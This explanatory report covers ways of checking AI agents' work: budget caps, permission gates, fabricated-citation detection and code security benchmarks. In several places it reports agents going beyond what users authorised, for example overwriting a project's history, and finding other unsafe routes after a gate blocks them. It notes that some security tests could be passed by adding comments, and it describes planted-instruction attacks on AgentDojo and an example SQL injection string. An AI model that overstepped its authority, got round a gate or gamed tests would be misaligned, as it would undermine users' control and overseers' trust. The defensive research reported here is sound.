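Budget information seems to help agents spend well. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hard web-search questions. It answered 12.6% correctly at 9.9 cents per question with a limit of 100 uses per tool, and 12.8% at 6.8 cents with a limit of ten and a running display of what remained. It makes sense to use a display to guide the agent and code to enforce the cap.

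Agents could plan better still if they knew what the rest of a task would cost, but they are poor at predicting it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models on four kinds of task, then replayed each run up to successive points. At each point, they asked the same model to estimate a range for the remaining cost or say that the task was impossible. In successful runs, the true cost fell within the range half the time for the best combination of model and task, and never for the worst. In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the cost more often than they overestimated it.

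In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" rating would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but it would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Agents predict their token use poorly before they start work. Bai and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual use. A separate predictor may be more useful, since *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task.

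### Whether the money was well spent

A spending or token cap limits useful work and waste alike. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, the models more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved.

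A lower cap would cut some of this waste, but it would also stop some runs that were about to succeed. Under the firm's $2 limit, a memo that cost $1.90 would pass even if it omitted the arbitration clause in the client's contract, while a run that would have found the clause at a cost of $2.10 would be stopped.

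## Permissions for agents that use tools

An agent that stays within its budget can still email the wrong person or pay the wrong account. Developers therefore put a gate between the agent and its tools. A gate is a program that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. The law firm's check of recipients against its approved list is a gate. Checking beforehand matters because emails can't be unsent and many payments can't be reversed.

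### Three rules for an email and payments assistant

*What Can Be Enforced?* follows an assistant that can send emails and transfer money for a user. It has three rules:

- never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on the approved list;
- never transfer more than a fixed total to any one payee in a day;
- after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

Code can enforce the revocation rule by storing only whether the user has revoked access and, once they have, blocking everything the assistant tries to send.

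The daily cap needs a running total for each payee. Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already paid a supplier $300 today. The gate adds each proposed amount to the total, so it would allow another $200 but block $201. A limit on the size of each transfer wouldn't cap the daily total, because the assistant could make ten transfers of $400. The date must come from a clock that the assistant can't change, since a new day resets the total.

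Code can check only part of the rule about personal data. It can look up the recipient in the approved list, but whether an email contains personal data depends on what the email means. Code can find a phone number by its pattern, but it would probably miss "the tenant above the bakery who just lost her job", which could identify someone just as well. The gate therefore needs a learned judge to check for personal data.

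The gate has to call the judge only when the recipient isn't on the list. The user could also remove the judge and block all email to unlisted recipients. This would keep personal data from reaching them, but it would also block harmless email, such as a reply to a new customer.

### What a gate can enforce

All three rules are safety properties, like the law firm's rule about recipients. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave a precise definition in 1987. A rule is a safety property if every run (a sequence of actions) that breaks it reaches a point after which nothing the agent does can make the run comply. The run up to that point is called a bad prefix. Under the daily cap, the transfer that takes the total past $500 completes a bad prefix, and a refund the next morning doesn't make the run comply.

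In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor that watches one run, and can only halt it, can enforce safety properties and nothing else. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves a similar result for gates, which block single actions and let the agent carry on. A gate is perfect if it stops every violation and never blocks or changes an action in a run that obeys the rule. The paper shows that a gate that can rely on any judgments it needs can be perfect exactly when the rule is a safety property and a program can tell whether a sequence of actions has already broken it.

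One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate records every action it has allowed and blocks the next one if it would complete a bad prefix. It therefore stops every violation and never blocks an action in a run that obeys the rule.

The other half shows that no perfect gate exists for any other kind of rule. If a rule isn't a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though, at every point, the run could still have gone on to comply. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of that run one by one. At each step, the history matches that of a run that ends up complying, so the gate has to allow the action. It therefore allows the entire violating run.

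A gate has to decide when the agent proposes an action, so it can't enforce, for example, the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the agent pays and never confirms, there is no moment when it has definitely broken the rule, because a confirmation could still come. The gate must allow the payment, since a payment followed by a confirmation is fine, and it can't get the money back afterwards. A system that could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule.

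The user can often replace such a rule with a similar safety property, such as "make no new payment until you have confirmed the last one". The gate can enforce this by blocking the second payment. At most one payment then stays unconfirmed, which is probably good enough for most users.

A gate also enforces badly written rules, so it helps to analyze the rules in advance, for example by testing whether they can ever block anything. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. An algorithm exists for a more limited language in which totals only increase, and that language can still express the daily cap and the revocation rule.

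### Missed violations and needless blocks

A judge typically scores each email on how likely it is to contain personal data, and the gate blocks emails that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but blocks more harmless emails. For any given miss rate, the information the judge receives limits how low the rate of false blocks can go, and adding judges given the same information can't lower that limit.

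Even a low miss rate adds up over many actions. Suppose a judge misses 1% of violations and the assistant proposes 50 emails that all break the rule. If the misses are independent, at least one email gets through about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99^50). Reducing that to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.1%. Violations are rarer than this in normal use. If each email has a one in ten chance of breaking the rule, a judge with the 1% miss rate lets a violation through in about 5% of 50-email runs. Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge that doesn't recognize some kind of personal data could miss it all 50 times.

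*What Can Be Enforced?* also reports tests of gates on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in some of the material agents read. Without a gate, the agent carried out the planted instruction in 45 of 949 runs. A strict gate cut this to four but blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 violations, a reduction that could be due to chance.

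A gate can also change what the agent does next. In a paired test of 389 tasks, 34 violations occurred only without the strict gate and five occurred only with it. Some of the five may be due to chance, but an agent whose first attempt fails may well try something worse. Developers therefore can't fully predict a gate's effect by scoring old records of an agent that ran without one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the permission checks in Claude Code, a widely used product. Fixed rules allow edits to files inside the user's project and the use of tools that can't change anything, such as file search. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a trained model that decides whether to block them. The model first makes a quick decision that favours blocking, then reasons at length about any action it has flagged.

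The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, the gate blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones, all real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

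The judge's 17% miss rate should be compared with the performance of human reviewers, who are often the alternative. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is large enough that routine human approval still looks like a weak safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

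### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

A gate can be correct about every action and still allow a result the user never agreed to. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with an assistant that shares calendar details. The user consents to limited disclosure, but messages that may each be acceptable alone can together reveal more than the user agreed to.

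With no guard, an agent based on the model Qwen3-30B exceeded the disclosure limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the stated purpose left 20 violations, because no single message looked wrong. A guard that tracked the total disclosed left none, and it blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. A limit on total disclosure is still a safety property, but as with the daily cap, the gate has to keep a record of what it has already allowed.

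A check that remembers everything in a single run can still miss a permission violation. Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a meeting and lets it share when they are free, but not why they are busy. If one busy slot is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10. If that same slot is a confidential interview, it offers slot 11. The free slots are identical in both cases, so the reason for the busy slot has affected what the assistant disclosed. A check can't detect this from either run alone, because each offer is normal by itself.

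The rule requires the assistant to disclose the same things in any two runs that have the same request and the same free slots. This is a hyperproperty, like the equal treatment of tenants and landlords, which means that a set of runs complies or doesn't, rather than each run on its own as with an ordinary rule.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of the calendar rule. A single run always discloses the same things as itself, so any run on its own satisfies the rule. Flagging it would be a false alarm, so a monitor with no false alarms can never flag anything. This is true however good the monitor's model is.

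They then tested nine language models on the two calendar runs, using ten scenarios three times each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three of the 30 trials, but also in one of 30 harmless trials. When shown both runs together, eight models flagged the problem every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it 17 times. The test doesn't show how often the models would flag a harmless pair, so it is better evidence that they need to see both runs than that they would be reliable auditors.

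Comparing runs is harder with a real agent because its choices are partly random. If two runs produce different offers, the agent might have used the confidential reason or just picked a free slot at random. An auditor has to run each version many times and use a statistical test, and the result will never be certain.

The result of an audit also depends on what it measures. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this way, they at first found a stable difference between the two versions. They then read the raw outputs and saw that the model had offered the same slots in both. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one version. After correcting this, they found no leak in 80 runs.

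Pandey and colleagues surveyed six published guard designs, and none of them compares runs. A developer could instead block every disclosure once the agent has read the private reasons, but this would cause many false alarms. It is usually simpler to prevent the problem by giving the component that writes the proposal only the list of free slots, so that the reasons can't affect what it writes.

### What policy engines cover

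Companies now sell gates as ready-made products. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a policy engine from Amazon's cloud business that runs outside the agent's code. Customers write rules in a language called Cedar, or in English that software converts to Cedar. The engine checks every request that passes through a gateway between the agent and its tools. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer's walkthrough, shows how Cedar rules can also use a classifier's confidence scores to block violent content. The code applies the score threshold exactly, but the classifier's score can still be wrong.

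Converting English into formal rules can also introduce mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Cedar is a different language and newer models may do better, but a customer should still read the converted rules before relying on them.

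According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), a gate's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate and the facts the gate receives are accurate. Their system, FORGE, records which messages and files could have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. The gate can't apply this rule from the email alone, because the same text might be harmless if it came from a public report.

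In one test, agents had to get a supervisor's approval before they read drug labels from a U.S. government database. With only written instructions, they made 40 unauthorized requests in 15 trials. FORGE prevented all of them, and the final answers were still correct in all 15 trials. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the share of tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, probably because a blocked agent received an explanation and could correct its mistake. FORGE's gate typically made each decision in less than a millisecond.

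FORGE interfered with ordinary tasks much more on AgentDojo. It cut the success rate of planted instructions from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Some of the remaining failures were in the agent's final written answer, which didn't pass through the gate.

The effect of a command can also depend on what happened earlier. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and runs the same upload command again. A list of permitted commands would treat the two uploads alike. Their system, *Tether*, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes which files it reads and writes, and holds any network request until it has checked the rules. Tether allows the first upload, marks the report as sensitive when the agent copies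 the inventory into it, and then blocks the second upload.

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with the learned judge in Claude Code on two benchmarks of coding and system administration. They tested the judge with its default settings and again with Tether's rules in its instructions.

| Gate | Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | MonitoringBenchHonest | 100% | 2.3% |
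| Judge, default | MonitoringBenchHonest | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| Judge, given the rules | MonitoringBenchHonest | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| Tether | LinuxArena | 100% | 5.0% |
| Judge, default | LinuxArena | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Judge, given the rules | LinuxArena | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs, but the comparison favors it. The comparison covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, and Sistla and colleagues refined their rules by testing them on benchmark runs. On LinuxArena, the judge with the rules stopped harm nearly as well and blocked fewer harmless runs.

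If harmful runs are rare, most blocks would be false alarms even if the gate caught every harmful run. If one run in a thousand were harmful, a gate with Tether's overall false-positive rate of 4.7% would block about 47 harmless runs for each harmful one. Many of Tether's false alarms came from edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and a user might want to know about those anyway.

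Other harmful actions break no rule about files or networks. For example, an agent might make a malicious change to a file it has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make.

### Checking that an action is valid

A gate can also catch an action that is permitted but malformed. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a checker that tests whether a shell command has correct syntax, calls a program that exists on the computer, and uses options that the program accepts. Althoubi tested the checker on 9,930 commands, of which 1,986 were valid.

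The syntax and program tests caught every syntax and program error and never rejected a valid command. Those errors made up half of the total only because Althoubi made the four kinds of error equally common. Adding the option test raised the share of errors caught to 95.8%, but the checker then rejected 10.0% of valid commands. Every false alarm involved a real option that the software had failed to find in the program's help text. Althoubi's solution is to let the syntax and program tests block a command and have the option test only issue a warning. This seems sensible for gates in general, at least where a missed error is easy to reverse.

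Some mistakes are easier to catch if the agent describes its action differently. An agent can edit a file by giving line numbers or by quoting the text it wants to replace. When Althoubi shifted the files by one line, edits by line number silently damaged 99.1% of them. Edits that required an exact match for the quoted text either worked or failed with an error the agent could correct.

These checks can confirm that a command will run as written, but not that it is the right command. Blocking bad actions doesn't guarantee a good result. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often found another unsafe way to proceed. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims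 as very weak. FORGE's airline results were much better, so the outcome may depend largely on whether a blocked agent has a safe alternative and can find it.

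## Citations in court filings and research papers

An invented case can look exactly like a real one, so a program that checks citations has to compare them with something outside the text. How hard that is depends on the question:

- Does the source exist?
- Are its details right, such as the author, year and page?
- Does it support the claim?
- Does it still hold, or has a later court overturned it?
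- Did the writer leave out a source that mattered more?

The questions get harder to automate in roughly that order. Writing for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes U.S. court records, Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matched four common mistakes with what catches each of them:

| Mistake | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | A case that doesn't exist | Citation Lookup, a free online tool |
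| Misstated case | A real case that doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| Bad law | A real case that a later court overturned or set aside | A commercial citator |
| Weak argument | A brief that gives up a point the client needed | A lawyer familiar with the client's situation |

A citator is a database that tracks how later decisions have treated earlier ones. Publishers have spent decades reading those decisions, so a lawyer with a subscription can look up whether a case still holds. No one can prepare a similar record of whether a case supports a lawyer's argument, because the argument is new each time. It is therefore easier to catch a citation to a case that no longer holds than one that misstates what a case says.

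### How a lookup works

A checker for research papers usually takes four steps:

1. It extracts the list of references from the document.
2. It parses each reference, separating the title from the authors, year and journal.
3. It searches one or more databases for the title and picks the closest match.
4. It flags the reference if even the closest match isn't close enough.

Mistakes at the first two steps are easy to overlook. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that one standard tool often lost the references after a page break, and sometimes extracted only about ten from a paper that had 50. A checker that relied on this tool would miss the other 40, so the paper could pass even if they were all invented.

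Matching needs some tolerance, because scanning errors and hyphens can alter a title slightly. Sakai and colleagues and Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, both score the similarity of two titles as

1 − d/m

where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other, and m is the length of the longer title. Both use a cutoff of about 0.9. In Xu and colleagues' data, only 0.4% of the citations in published papers scored 0.9 or less, so the cutoff shouldn't cause many false alarms. It can miss a fake that closely resembles a real title, though. Suppose a real study has a 100-character title ending "in adults", and a model cites a nonexistent study with the same title except that it ends "in infants". At most seven characters differ, so the score is about 0.93 and the fake passes.

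A cited work may exist even if its title isn't in the database, so checkers usually search several places. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched 95.1% of references on their first attempt. They then used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and to clean up badly parsed titles. This reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

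The databases can also contain fakes. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that other papers cite but that don't correspond to any real publication. Their procedure accepted a title if there was consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. This is a reasonable way to avoid flagging obscure but real works, but it would also accept a fake that enough papers had cited.

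All three of these automatic checks cover only titles, so they can't detect errors in the other details. A program could also compare the authors and year, but it would need to allow for initials and for preprints that came out a year before the published version. Links need checking too. One paper that Sakai and colleagues examined cites a journal article about AI and language learning, with page numbers, but the article doesn't exist and the link goes to a real paper on a different subject. A program that tested only whether the link worked would have accepted the citation.

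### How common fabricated references are

Zhao and colleagues conducted the largest of these studies, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles. The researchers measured the share of references that the lookup failed to match over time, and didn't try to decide which individual references were fake. That share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and they counted only the increase above the earlier level.

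By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

This method avoids attributing ordinary typos to AI, but it would also count anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. The evidence that AI is the main cause is fairly good. The increase was larger in fields, and in individual papers, where more of the writing showed signs of AI use.

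Two smaller studies confirmed fake citations by hand. Xu and colleagues ran their checker on papers from conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 citations, which 16 people spent about a month checking. Sakai and colleagues checked papers from three computational linguistics conferences and their workshops.

| Study | References checked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
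| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million, 2020–2025 | Increase in unmatched references since 2022 | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million, 2020–2025 | Papers with a citation confirmed as invalid | 1.07% of papers; 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 742,000, 2024–2025 | Papers with a reference confirmed as fabricated | 1.65% of papers; 2.59% in 2025 |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, although they look similar, because one study counts references and the other two count papers. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations and confirmed that 739 (0.03%) were invalid, less than a tenth of the rate that Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv.

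Much of that difference probably comes from the dates, because the 0.03% is an average over six years and the arXiv figure is for a single month near the end of a steep rise. The standard of proof also differs. Xu and colleagues counted a citation only if a person had confirmed it was invalid, while Zhao and colleagues counted the whole statistical excess. Sakai and colleagues, who describe their result as a lower bound, looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences they were studying, and stopped checking a paper once they had found one fake.

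Some invalid citations have nothing to do with AI. In Xu and colleagues' sample, an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid citation, and almost three years of that period came before ChatGPT.

Models themselves invent references far more often than these figures suggest. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for citations, each model fabricated between 14% and 95% of those it gave. Authors must be discarding most of the fakes or finding most of their references in other ways.

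### Why most flags are false alarms

Fabricated references are rare, so most flags can be wrong even when the checker is fairly accurate, as with the gates that block agents' actions. Suppose a publisher checks 100,000 references, of which 0.5% are fabricated. The checker catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1.5% of the real references, close to the share that Zhao and colleagues had not matched before their final search. It would then flag 475 fakes and about 1,490 real references.

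| | Fabricated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 1,493 | 1,968 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 98,007 | 98,032 |

Only 475 of the 1,968 flags, or about 24%, are right. Catching all 500 fakes would raise this share to only 25%, but cutting the false alarm rate on real references from 1.5% to 0.1% would raise it to about 83%.

The published studies had similar results. Xu and colleagues confirmed 29% of the citations their program flagged. Sakai and colleagues found a fake citation in only 10% of the 2,950 papers with at least one flag. The proportion was 5% for papers with one flag and 61% for papers with four, and all ten papers with nine or more flags contained a fake. Parsing errors rarely affect many references in the same paper, so several flags are much stronger evidence than one.

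A conference could save work by investigating only papers with at least four flags, but it would miss most of the papers with fake citations. Sakai and colleagues found at least one fake in 295 papers, and only 59 of those had four or more flags. Most of the others had one or two. Among all papers with at least four flags, about 77% contained a fake.

A publisher therefore shouldn't reject papers automatically because of a flag. Even a confirmed fake reference doesn't prove that the author used AI, because people also copy them from other papers and search engines. Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties for this reason, and suggest giving authors tools to check their references before they submit.

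That suggestion also makes false flags much easier to deal with. A paper with 42 references, about the average in their sample, would get 0.6 false flags at the 1.5% rate. An author who has read the source can usually clear up a false flag quickly, whereas the publisher in the example would have to investigate nearly 2,000 references that its staff had never seen.

An existence check is easy to run and finds errors that people mostly miss, though a real source may still not support the claim. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 77% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 42% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of nonexistent references get past arXiv's moderators, whose job doesn't include a systematic audit of references. Zhao's team also followed bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85%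 of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. A routine lookup could remove many of these before anyone had to decide whether the remaining references were relevant.

### Fake cases in court

Fabricated citations also appear in court filings, where they have more immediate consequences. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

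Looking up the citations would have been an obvious safeguard. The Free Law Project's software for developers can check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its database. But U.S. citations identify a case by volume and page, so an invented citation can accidentally match a real case. *Mata*, for example, starts on page 443 of volume 678 of a series called the Federal Supplement. If a model attached those numbers to an imaginary case, a search by number would find *Mata*, so the checker also has to compare the case names.

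The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated fakes. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem in the courts.

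The decline is encouraging, but the fourth quarter wasn't over, and the database can't show how many fakes there are. Charlotin counts cases in which a court decision addresses the fabricated material, so fakes that nobody noticed are left out.

Sobel, Liu and Park tried to measure the total number of fake citations by examining millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid case citations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Fakes may be rare, but one explanation they offer is that humans are bad at citation too. If typos already make 2% of citations invalid, for example, an extra 0.05% from AI would be hard to see. A count of invalid citations would also miss real cases that lawyers misdescribe.

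Courts have started to see more false quotations and false statements of law in filings. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit said in February 2026 that citation problems now often take these forms, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026).

### Real cases and false law

A dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery shows how a false statement of law can survive a correction. The judge, Lori Will (2026), described the events in a July 1 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. In January, the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version.

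The new version no longer had quotation marks around the false statements, but it still included the statements. For example, it cited a real 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, as showing that Delaware courts recognize that fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with the organizations they serve. Will found no such idea in *Perconti*, which is about using corporate funds for personal benefit. The lawyer still insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

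Will wrote that the correction had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". She ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she shouldn't sanction them. In November the court fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer had given the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. He also chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so inexperience with AI doesn't explain the mistake.

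An existence check would have accepted *Perconti* in both versions of the brief. A program that searched each cited opinion for the quoted words could have caught the fabricated quotations in the first version, because text in quotation marks should appear word for word in the source. Once the lawyer deleted the marks, the program would have had nothing to search for. The corrected brief still misstated the law, but it was harder to check automatically.

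### Checking support automatically

To check a paraphrase, a program has to find the claim, get the full text of the source, pick out the relevant passages, and use a trained model to assess whether they support the claim. Many sources can't be checked this way because their full text is unavailable. Zhao and colleagues could get reference lists for the SSRN papers but not the papers themselves, and a model given only a title or abstract can't determine whether page 30 supports a claim.

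Judging whether a source supports a claim is less clear-cut than looking up whether the source exists. The source may show only that two things occur together when the writer says that one causes the other, or it may support only part of a sentence. In a court opinion, the relevant passage may be the judge's summary of an argument that the court goes on to reject.

Zhao and colleagues believe that citing a real reference for a claim it doesn't support is more common than citing a fabricated one. They say researchers are still developing reliable ways to detect such mismatches.

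AI legal research tools that retrieve real sources before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. These rates are for tools that write answers, so they don't show how well a separate checker would catch the mistakes, and newer tools may do better.

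Research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, may have contributed to the rise in fabricated references. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that generate citations automatically. They have no direct evidence for this, but the increase continued through 2025 as models and retrieval improved.

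An imperfect support checker could still be useful, partly because the errors it looks for are more common than nonexistent citations. Suppose 10% of the citations in a set of briefs don't support their claims, and the checker catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 citations, it would flag 80 bad ones and 90 good ones, so 47% of its flags would be right. That is nearly twice the figure for the existence checker in the earlier example, even though that checker makes far fewer mistakes. But the support checker would also miss 20 bad citations, so a lawyer couldn't safely skip the ones it had passed.

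The law firm can make the lawyer's reading easier by requiring the model to quote the passage it relies on for each claim. Ordinary code can confirm that the passage appears in the source, and the lawyer can start by comparing it with the claim. In *Leiske*, this requirement would have called for a passage from *Perconti* about fiduciaries' financial stakes, but *Perconti* has no such passage. The lawyer would still have to read the text around each passage to check that it wasn't, for example, from a dissent.

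### Sources that are missing

Checking each citation in a brief can't detect a case that the brief leaves out. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points that their client didn't need to give up. The cases still cited in such a brief can all be real, relevant and valid. A program could compare a new brief with the earlier filings and list the missing arguments, but a lawyer who knows the case would have to decide whether dropping each one was a mistake.

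Some omissions are visible only across many documents. Zhao and colleagues examined the valid references in papers that also contained fabricated ones. Compared with those in similar papers from the same month and field, these references more often cited researchers who were already productive and widely cited. Zhao and colleagues think this is probably because AI tools also suggested many of the valid references and favor prominent authors. They call the evidence suggestive, since researchers whose papers contain fabricated references may choose sources differently from others. If they are right, less prominent researchers are losing citations, and looking up each reference would not reveal the loss.

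## Code that passes its tests

Code is easier to check than a legal brief in one respect, because a computer can run it and compare the results with what the programmer wanted. Developers do this with a test suite, a set of small programs that each run the code on a chosen input and check for the expected output.

Suppose the law firm asks a coding agent for a tool that finds a client's record by name. One test might put three clients in a trial database, search for "Smith", and check that only Smith's record comes back. Another might search for a name that isn't there. If both pass, the tool works for those two searches. The firm assumes it works for other searches too, which is usually reasonable because code that can find Smith can probably find Jones.

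Test suites can't try every possible input. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Programmers therefore have to choose which inputs to test, and they tend to pick the ones they expect from ordinary users.

### Working code with security flaws

Suppose the agent's tool builds each database query by pasting the user's text between quotation marks:

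`SELECT * FROM clients WHERE name = 'Smith'`

This works for Smith. But someone could type `x' OR '1'='1` into the search box. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command:

`SELECT * FROM clients WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

One always equals one, so the condition is true for every row and the tool returns every client's record. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The standard fix is to send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

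A search for "Smith" gives the same result with or without the fix, so neither of the firm's tests can detect the flaw. A test with the name O'Brien would have exposed it by accident, because the apostrophe breaks the query. The defect is there when the tests run but causes no harm until someone exploits it, which may take years or never happen.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents leave flaws like this. It uses 150 vulnerabilities from real software. The code around each one is removed at three scales, giving 450 tasks: a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the missing code should do but never mention security. Once the agent has finished, one hidden set of tests checks whether the code works and another attacks the running program.

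Wu and colleagues also checked that their tests worked. The original vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code had to pass both. They then pasted the lines of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when a program runs, and required that version to fail. This was sensible because many of the tests they had inherited only searched the source code for certain text, so an agent could pass some of them by adding the right comment.

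The six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1%, and the others managed 16.4% to 24.7%. (Security alone would be a poor measure, since an agent that wrote nothing would pass every security test.)

In one task, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it used a standard file reader that lets an uploaded file specify which program objects to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted version of the same reader and passed all the tests.

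GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked on 89.1% of tasks, but about 72% of that working code was vulnerable. Passing functional tests is therefore weak evidence of security where security matters. These results don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable, because each task comes from a place where developers had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favored difficult cases.

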